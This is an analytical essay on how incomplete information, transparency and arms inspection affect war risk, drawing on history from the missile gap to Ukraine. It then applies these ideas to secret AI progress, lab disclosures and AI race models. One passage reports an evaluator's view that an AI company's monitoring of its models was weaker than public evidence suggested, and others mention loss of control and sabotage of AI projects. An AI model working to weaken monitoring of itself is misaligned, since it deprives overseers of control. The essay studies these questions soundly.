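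Powell thinks incomplete information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. He quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of war, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. Ignorance of the other side's strength is then probably no longer the reason they keep fighting.

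### When information brings bad news

A government may attack because its rival is about to become stronger, so transparency that reveals such a shift can start a war. Suppose the declining state in the example isn't sure whether its rival will rise. If the rival stays as it is, peace can be worth up to 0.80 to the declining state. If the rival rises, and the declining state has offered terms that either kind of rival would accept, peace is worth at most 0.44. The declining state keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of a rise is below about 56 per cent.

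| Estimated chance that the rival is about to rise | Without disclosure | With full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | peace | war one time in three |
| Two in three | war | war two times in three |

Whether disclosure helps prevent war depends on how much a government already suspects its rivals. A trusting government that cared only about avoiding war would do better not to know whether they were a threat. A suspicious one would attack without that information, so disclosure would at least spare the rivals that were not a threat.

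Powell sees something like the first row in the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany without knowing how far Hitler meant to go. As they learned more, they grew more doubtful that he could be satisfied. A few days before the war began, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Neville Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell grants that the Germans may have misjudged Britain's willingness to fight for Poland in 1939. But he finds it much harder to blame the same misjudgment for their air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940, because by then Britain had shown that it would fight.

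In these examples, the shift in power happens whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which governments choose. If a rival can see the investment in time, it can deter it by threatening a preventive war, so peace prevails in their model when arming is perfectly visible. When it isn't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

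The numbers above give a rough idea of how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose the weaker state gets 0.3 of the territory in peace and can start a free, secret weapons programme that would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. If nobody notices, it will get at least 0.57 in all. If its rival finds out, the rival will start a preventive war, which is worth 0.2 to the weaker state. On average, the weaker state gains from the programme unless the chance of discovery is above about 73 per cent. Inspectors who caught half of such programmes would not deter this state, and their failure to find one would not reassure its rival much.

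Disclosing a shift in power that is already under way can therefore lead to war, but the expectation of disclosure can prevent a shift from starting. That expectation can deter weapons programmes, which a government can cancel, but not economic growth, which no government is likely to give up to reassure a neighbour.

### Arming when others can see

Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that the forces a government builds depend partly on who can observe them. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask where private information about strength comes from. In their models, neither side starts with any. Both invest in their forces and then bargain, and each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, although this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree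 about the balance of power.

Suppose a state can pay 0.2 to arm, which raises its chance of winning a war from 0.25 to 0.75, and its rival can't see whether it has done so. War again costs each side 0.1. If the rival were sure that the state had armed, it would offer 0.65, which the state could accept without having armed. If the rival were sure that the state had not armed, it would offer 0.15, and the state would do better to arm and fight. Neither choice is stable if the rival can predict it, so the state has to be unpredictable about whether it arms.

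In the solution, the state arms with probability 71 per cent, and the rival makes the generous offer with probability 60 per cent. War breaks out when the state has armed and the rival makes the low offer, about 29 per cent of the time. All the uncertainty that leads to war comes from the two governments' own choices.

If the rival could see the arms, the state would always buy them, since 0.65 minus the price of 0.2 is more than 0.15. The rival would then offer 0.65, and there would be no war. But in this example neither government has a reason to ask for transparency, because the state expects 0.45 and its rival 0.35 with or without it. The cost of the extra arms exactly offsets the saving from avoiding war.

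## What has happened when states could see more of each other's forces?

Governments that don't want to reveal their arsenals may still lose the ability to hide them. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Soviet leaders rejected the idea as a cover for spying. Five years later an American satellite photographed Soviet territory without their consent.

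### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more such missiles than they did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The best American evidence came from U-2 spy planes, until the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960 and Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts. The CIA's satellite programme, Corona, failed in its first twelve attempts and began to work in August 1960, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*.

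In June 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, after studying more satellite photographs, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the weapons that a Soviet lead in missiles would justify, dissented and gave a higher figure. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

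The Americans had been too pessimistic, whereas Blainey blamed wars on excessive optimism, so correcting their mistake made Washington more confident. On 21 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could hit back after a Soviet attack at least as hard as the Soviets could hit first. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech could not have caused that concession.

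The exposure of Soviet weakness ended Nikita Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, but historians often count it among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which brought on the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Aerial photographs helped end that crisis because they revealed the missiles before most were ready to fire and gave President John F. Kennedy time to negotiate.

The effect on spending was also mixed. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961. He did not reverse the buildup after the September estimate, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Air Force commanders had wanted several thousand, so the photographs may have helped limit the programme. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that the satellites had shown American guesses to be far off, and that the country had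 been building things it did not need.

### Satellites and serious disputes

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied whether reconnaissance satellites affected how often pairs of states had militarised disputes that killed many people between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

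In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, they add that the result holds after controlling for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show how many wars satellites have prevented. Deadly disputes between states are rare, so even a large proportional fall would mean only a few fewer disputes.

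Early and Gartzke think satellites reduce conflict by making surprise attacks harder. Most spying stops working once the victim discovers it and expels the spy or closes the leak, but a satellite keeps working even when everyone knows it is there. A government preparing an invasion therefore knows its rival can watch the preparations. The rival is less afraid of a surprise attack, so it has less reason to strike first.

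This mechanism can work without changing anyone's estimate of relative strength. In the last section's example of a first-strike advantage, no division satisfied both states because each expected more than half the prize from attacking first. Suppose satellites cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.55. The two states' expected gains from attacking first then add up to 0.90, less than the whole prize, so a deal becomes possible even though the governments agreed about the odds both before and after.

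Preventing surprise attacks would explain why satellites protect the state that owns them. It explains less well why a potential attacker's satellites also lower the risk of conflict, since good photographs should help an attacker choose its targets. Early and Gartzke argue that the target knows about this advantage and makes concessions instead of fighting. Blainey's theory suggests another explanation, that an attacker with photographs is less likely to overrate its chances. The data record which states had satellites and which fought, but not what governments believed, so they cannot separate these explanations. One test would be to compare wars that began with a surprise attack with wars that followed an open build-up. If satellites work only by preventing surprise, only wars that began with a surprise attack should have become rarer.

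States with satellites may also avoid serious fights for other reasons. The first three to have satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons. France, Israel and India, which got satellites later, also had nuclear weapons, and Japan, Germany and Italy are American allies. Few satellite owners lack both nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed ally, so even controlling for nuclear weapons could not cleanly separate the effect of watching a rival from the effect of being able to destroy it. The bias could also run in the other direction, because a government that feels threatened has more reason to buy satellites.

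Seeing an army also does not reveal what its government will do with it. In July 1990 American satellites photographed Iraqi divisions gathering near Kuwait. Most officials in Washington thought Iraq was trying to pressure Kuwait in their dispute over oil, but Iraq invaded within weeks.

### Why governments refuse inspection

Satellites show only what is outdoors and large enough to recognise. To learn more, a government needs its rival's cooperation, which it rarely gets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* with the puzzle of why rivals refuse. A state with nothing to hide could prove it by letting inspectors in, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

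They argue that inspectors checking whether a state is cheating also see how it guards its bases, how good its permitted weapons are and what it lacks, all of which would help an attacker. An inspection agreement therefore has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

The last section's example can illustrate the argument. In it, a secret weapons programme would raise the weaker state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the weaker state now gets a quarter of the territory in peace. Suppose also that inspections thorough enough to catch every programme would raise the stronger state's chance of winning by the amount in the first column, and that less thorough inspections would raise it proportionally less.

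| Military gain to the stronger state from full access | Lowest rate of detection that deters cheating | Highest rate at which the stronger state still prefers peace | Inspection deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 100% | possible |
| 0.2 | 64% | 75% | possible |
| 0.5 | 51% | 30% | impossible |

The rate needed for deterrence decreases down the table because a state caught cheating while its defences are exposed does worse in the war that follows, but the safe rate decreases faster. In the last row, no other division that both sides prefer to war would help either.

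The second requirement is a commitment problem. The stronger state would like to promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn, but the weaker state cannot rely on that promise. Coe and Vaynman point out that without this problem, a suspected state could always end the uncertainty about its arming by letting inspectors in.

Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security service that protected him and had hidden the programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

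In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind. High-level American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might be another motive.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspections is more convincing than their claim about the war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited palaces and found no active nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway the following March.

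Governments also refuse inspections because they want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain and France had imposed inspections on Germany after 1918 and believed they could work on land and in the air, but Britain would not accept them for itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen so low that Britain was safe only while other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise of help against Germany if it saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Transparency would have corrected France's overestimate of British strength, which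 British ministers thought was helping to keep the peace.

In the Cold War, which weapons the superpowers could limit depended on how well they could monitor them. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, by which time each side could reliably count the other's missile silos by satellite. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller, travelled on trucks and could move at night, so a ban on them required inspectors.

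The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, negotiators limited the most intrusive monitoring to a single factory, where a sensor could detect banned missiles leaving the gate without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

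Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in the most expensive rivalries, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending a safer method of inspection would have saved.

### When a third party supplies the information

An outside body can sometimes supply information that rivals would not give each other. Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006) compares five cases: the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after the Napoleonic Wars, and United Nations peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia.

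The Concert's first crisis is the case closest to a dispute over relative power. In late 1814 Prussia claimed Saxony with Russian support, and Tsar Alexander dared the other powers to drive his 200,000 soldiers out of Poland. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to resist. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, told Alexander about it the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. Lindley thinks that governments could not have exchanged such news so quickly before they met in one place. Alexander learned that he would face a stronger coalition than he had expected, though the news calmed nobody's fears. It worked because the three powers chose to reveal the alliance at once.

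UN peacekeepers had less information to add where rivals already knew each other well. Israel and Syria had good intelligence about each other on the Golan Heights, so they learned little from UN inspections, and the inspectors lacked the staff and procedures to check the agreement thoroughly. In Cyprus, each side often assumed the worst when the other repaired a fortification, regardless of the UN's reports. The missions in Cambodia and Namibia did much better, because people there had few reliable sources of news. Some Cambodians believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio transmitters that would reveal their votes. UN radio broadcasts helped dispel such rumours, and 90 per cent of voters took part.

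Lindley concludes that transparency helped moderately in many instances and rarely did harm. He thinks it works best when people have few competing sources of information and their mistaken fears are not too deeply rooted. Rival general staffs with their own spies and long-held doctrines usually don't meet these conditions. His cases also provide little evidence about whether transparency prevents war between states, because peacekeepers normally arrive after the two sides have agreed to stop fighting.

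Lindley thinks that limiting information almost certainly helped to prevent deadlock when Henry Kissinger mediated between Israel and Syria in 1974. Kissinger filtered and delayed what each side learned of the other's positions.

### The end of agreed transparency

Russia and the United States no longer inspect each other's nuclear forces. Under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, each could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and make up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. Inspectors could count the warheads, which the host was allowed to cover to hide their design.

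The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's information exchange, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

New START expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in force, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In their February podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

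On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (AP, 2026).

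These gaps in knowledge are unlikely to produce mutual optimism by themselves. Either of the two largest nuclear powers could destroy the other even if its rival's estimate of its arsenal were wrong by several hundred warheads. The greater danger is probably that a shortage of facts will lead a country to exaggerate a threat and arm against it, as Americans did in 1957.

The agreements on conventional forces in Europe dealt more directly with surprise and relative strength. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, more than thirty countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. Officials from the host country flew on board, and any member could buy copies of the pictures, so countries without satellites benefited most. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia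 left in December 2021.

The Vienna Document is a political agreement among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They promise to exchange figures on their forces every year, to announce large exercises in advance and to admit some inspectors. A member worried by another's unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine sent Russia such a demand on 11 February 2022, when Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's borders, and Russia did not answer within the 48 hours. Russia stopped supplying its yearly figures after the invasion.

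### The winter of 2021–22

Russia's silence hid very little. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up from the autumn of 2021, and newspapers printed the pictures. The American government also released secret intelligence. In December 2021, officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. In the following weeks, the American and British governments described Russian plans to stage a pretext for war and to install a friendly government in Kyiv. Early and Gartzke, writing for the news service 360info in the first months of the war, say the warnings were specific enough to force Russian commanders to adjust their plans.

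Russia attacked Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia had its own reconnaissance satellites, and the American company SpaceX had launched one for Ukraine that January, so nominally both sides had them. Early and Gartzke compare satellites to security cameras, which deter many crimes but not all. One war does not refute a tendency across sixty years, but this one helps separate their explanation from Blainey's. Vladimir Putin had lost most of the advantage of surprise but still expected a quick victory, and that expectation was enough for him to attack.

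The published intelligence was about Russian troops, which Putin already knew about. He misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight and how much Western governments would help them, and the intelligence addressed neither. The CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn Russian officials of the consequences of an invasion. Washington could threaten sanctions, but it had little evidence that the invasion itself would fail, because most of its own analysts expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

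The governments that received the warnings did not fully believe them either. Ukraine's leaders doubted that a full invasion would come, and many foreign observers thought Putin was bluffing to win concessions from NATO. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had seen the same build-up as the Americans but had expected Putin to choose another course, because conquering Ukraine would cost Russia so much. The French judged that cost more accurately than Putin did, which is why they misjudged what he would do.

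## Could hidden progress in AI leave rivals with incompatible expectations?

Governments can count tanks and missile silos by satellite, but progress in artificial intelligence (AI) consists mostly of software. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that the important advances lie in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can hardly assess. She thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan for itself in many fields. In that period governments expect something powerful but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it.

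### From a hidden model to a war

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. A company, and any government it informs, therefore has private information about its own best model but sees only its rivals' released models. If two rivals have both made a secret breakthrough, each may think it leads.

Suppose each of two laboratories has a 30 per cent chance of having made a secret breakthrough, and both know this. A laboratory that has made one thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival has not. If it would win with the only breakthrough and have an even chance if both had one, it puts its chance of winning the race at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. When both have made a breakthrough, their estimates add up to 1.70, even though neither has made a mistake.

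This optimism is about a technology race, and it becomes mutual optimism about a war only if each government also believes that its lead would help it win one. If a lead raised the leader's chance of winning a war only from 0.50 to 0.55, each government would put its own chance at 0.535. The two estimates would total 1.07, so a deal would still exist if war cost the two sides together at least 0.07 of the prize. If a lead raised the chance to 0.90, the estimates would total 1.56.

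Nobody, including the governments that might be ahead, knows which of these numbers is closer to the truth. Two governments with the same doubts have the same expectations about a war, so shared ignorance does not by itself make their expectations incompatible. The danger comes when they guess differently, and showing each other their models would not then resolve the disagreement.

Optimism about the race can also do harm without a war. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down together. Suppose the two laboratories in the example could agree to stop racing and divide the benefits, while racing risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each expects to win with probability 0.85 provided there is no disaster, no division will satisfy both unless they put the risk of disaster above about 41 per cent.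 As in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, a laboratory should suspect a breakthrough when its rival refuses to slow down, but the refusal is weak evidence because companies also race for revenue.

The secrets also belong to companies, not to the governments that decide whether to go to war. A government may know less about its own country's best model than the engineers who built it. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. If a rival stole a model and nobody noticed, the victim would believe it was ahead when both had the same model.

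The steps from hidden progress to war have very different support.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Laboratories keep important evidence of progress secret | Direct evidence from late 2026 |
| Each side concludes that it leads | Deduction from a model, with little public evidence of what Washington or Beijing believes |
| A lead in AI is worth a great deal in war | Analogy with earlier weapons |
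| The expected gain is larger than the cost of the war | Analogy, and nuclear weapons count against it |

### What the laboratories disclose

"Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The paper focused mainly on how much of the work of building better AI is now done by AI, because a laboratory that automates this work could pull ahead quickly. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

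IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI helped, and separate Claude models graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was rated fully autonomous, but more than 90 per cent was rated at or above the level at which AI collaborates. The report appeared on the day Anthropic released the figures, so Chinese officials could read them as soon as most Americans could.

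OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, publishes different measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, for every day of human work. A November update of the same name reported that agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at about three-quarters of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

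These figures don't measure military strength, and they don't show which company is ahead. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate could stay flat while the agents get much better. OpenAI itself says that measures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret. Anthropic's figure also depends on Claude's judgment of itself.

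Estimates of the pace of progress at a single company vary too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

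Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up can depend heavily on the starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, compares two of the company's own estimates, which put growth on the index at 1.86 times its earlier rate if the faster period began with one earlier model and 4.28 times if it began with the next. In the two months before Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the top score rose by about 8 points, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The commentary's author, who had written about the future pace of AI shortly before, admits to having completely failed to anticipate the jump. An outsider with good public data was therefore wrong by several months of progress, which is the kind of surprise that the argument from secrecy requires.

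### What Anthropic held back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that laboratories withhold important facts. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Japan had the same motive for hiding its strengths from Russia in 1904, but Anthropic's rivals are mostly commercial.

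The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report also differed. In the public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The difference between the versions was small, and no foreign government would have misjudged the United States badly because of it, but a twofold speedup was close to the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models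 was low, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

In a separate review in October, METR wrote that examples Anthropic withheld from the public had led it to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Hidden evidence can therefore change the mind of a well-informed reader, though this finding concerns safety and does not show that Anthropic's models are stronger than outsiders think.

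Disclosure through an evaluator works only if the other side trusts the evaluator. Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit that reports on an American company under terms that let the company remove evidence. They might reasonably wonder whether the company was hiding weakness or strength.

Some uncertainty would remain even if Anthropic published everything. METR writes that much of the withheld evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. In May, METR also found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's model gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

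### Reading the same evidence differently

Careful readers can disagree widely about how much gains in staff productivity speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive, and that doubling the overall pace of AI progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt about the fourfold figure and guesses that progress would already double if employees worked about five times as fast. A fourfold gain would therefore be most of what a doubling requires by Redwood's estimate, but only a tenth by Anthropic's.

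Forecasts differ even more. In the 2025 collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps, in the same volume, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Their definitions differ, but Brundage thought his prediction would satisfy almost any reasonable definition of AGI that left out robots.

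Forecasting groups disagree by a similar margin. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which builds detailed scenarios of AI development, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Not all of the gap is a difference in judgment, because the two groups answered different questions and the AI Futures Project had several more months of evidence, although the panel's question was, if anything, about an easier achievement.

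Disagreement of this kind can produce mutual optimism between two governments that know everything about each other's models. Suppose both know that country A leads in AI, and both agree that A would win a war with probability 0.7 if AI proves decisive and 0.5 if it does not. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will prove decisive, while B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.66, and B puts its own at 0.46. These add up to 1.12, so no deal exists if the two sides' combined losses from war would be less than 0.12 of the value at stake.

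Inspection would not make the two governments' estimates agree, because they start from different beliefs, as in Smith and Stam's model. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly warns that soldiers, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians interpret uncertainty differently even within one government, and that diplomacy cannot entirely resolve such differences between countries.

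The forecasters do disagree, but it is unclear whether governments disagree in the same way. Most of these forecasters live in the same few countries and argue about when AI will become powerful, while mutual optimism requires each government to hold the view that favours itself. Two governments that both expected AI to be decisive soon, and agreed about which of them was ahead, would not disagree about the odds of winning a war. Their problem would instead be that the one behind expected to be much weaker later.

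### When knowing the rival's progress makes a race worse

The best-known model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses its level of safety. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so caution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get less, unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0.

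Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that more teams, more hostility between them, and more information all raise the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to a maximum. Hostility in the model is highest when the loser gets nothing from a rival's safe victory.

| Maximum capability | What the loser gets if the winner's AI is safe | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
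|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When both teams know both capabilities, the leading team's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. In the first and last rows, a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe and still win. With a lead of 0.5 it takes a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and with a lead of 0.1 a 90 per cent risk, since otherwise the team behind could pass it by being slightly more reckless. A team that doesn't know either capability, even its own, has to allow for every possible gap when it chooses its level of safety. It is more careful because cutting safety is less likely to change who wins.

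In every row, the safest condition is the one where neither team knows any capability, including its own. Real laboratories test their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Letting each team see the other's capability helps in the second row, where losing matters less to the teams, and hurts in the third, where they are bitter rivals and capability counts for more. It makes no difference in the first row.

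*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar trade-off between safety and performance to states that want to deploy a dangerous military technology, and compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Revealing capabilities can reduce competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close.

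Blainey argues that two governments are safest when they agree about their relative strength. In these race models, an accident is most likely when both sides agree that the race is close, because each can still win by taking more risk. The models cover only the risk of an accident, not war, so their results do not contradict his claim. A government might have to weigh a smaller danger of war against a larger danger of an accident.

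The more a disaster harms people outside the team that caused it, the less the team's self-interest protects them. In Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), ignoring safety is faster and cheaper, but only the risk-takers lose their benefits in a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, everyone loses. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared danger may also have a benefit, because growing risks of misuse and loss of control in his models of the race could create conditions for the rivals to cooperate.

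Publishing evidence of a lead could make the lagging side more reckless if real developers behave as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more reassuring about most rivalries. In their model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable, but highly hostile rivals behave differently.

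### Attacking a rival's programme

Hidden progress can also make a government too pessimistic. If it cannot see its rival's models, it could imagine an AI version of the missile gap. Much of the writing on AI and war is about this fear of falling behind. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce "a decisive wonder weapon" and give whoever got it first a large advantage (The Washington Times, 2025).

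A government that believed this about its rival would have a reason to attack early, like the declining state in the earlier example of a commitment problem. Leaders who trusted Brundage's forecast might think the rival's rise likely enough to justify an attack, while those who trusted Kreps's would probably wait. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which the newsletter Import AI discusses, likewise finds that the odds of such an attack depend on what leaders believe about the technology. Import AI concludes that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

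Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the 2025 collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to gain that ability. It could use a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination instead of open war, and the victim might not be able to prove who was responsible.

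Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this vulnerability could be a source of stability. In their account, states would be deterred from seeking sole control of a superhuman AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They insist that they are describing a form of deterrence that may already be emerging, not advocating attacks.

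As in Debs and Monteiro's model of arming, this kind of deterrence depends on rivals seeing each other's projects in time. If a laboratory could finish a decisive system in secret, its rivals would find out too late to sabotage it. A government that feared this might strike on suspicion. The proposal also assumes that both sides recognise which projects are dangerous, though forecasters with access to the published figures disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

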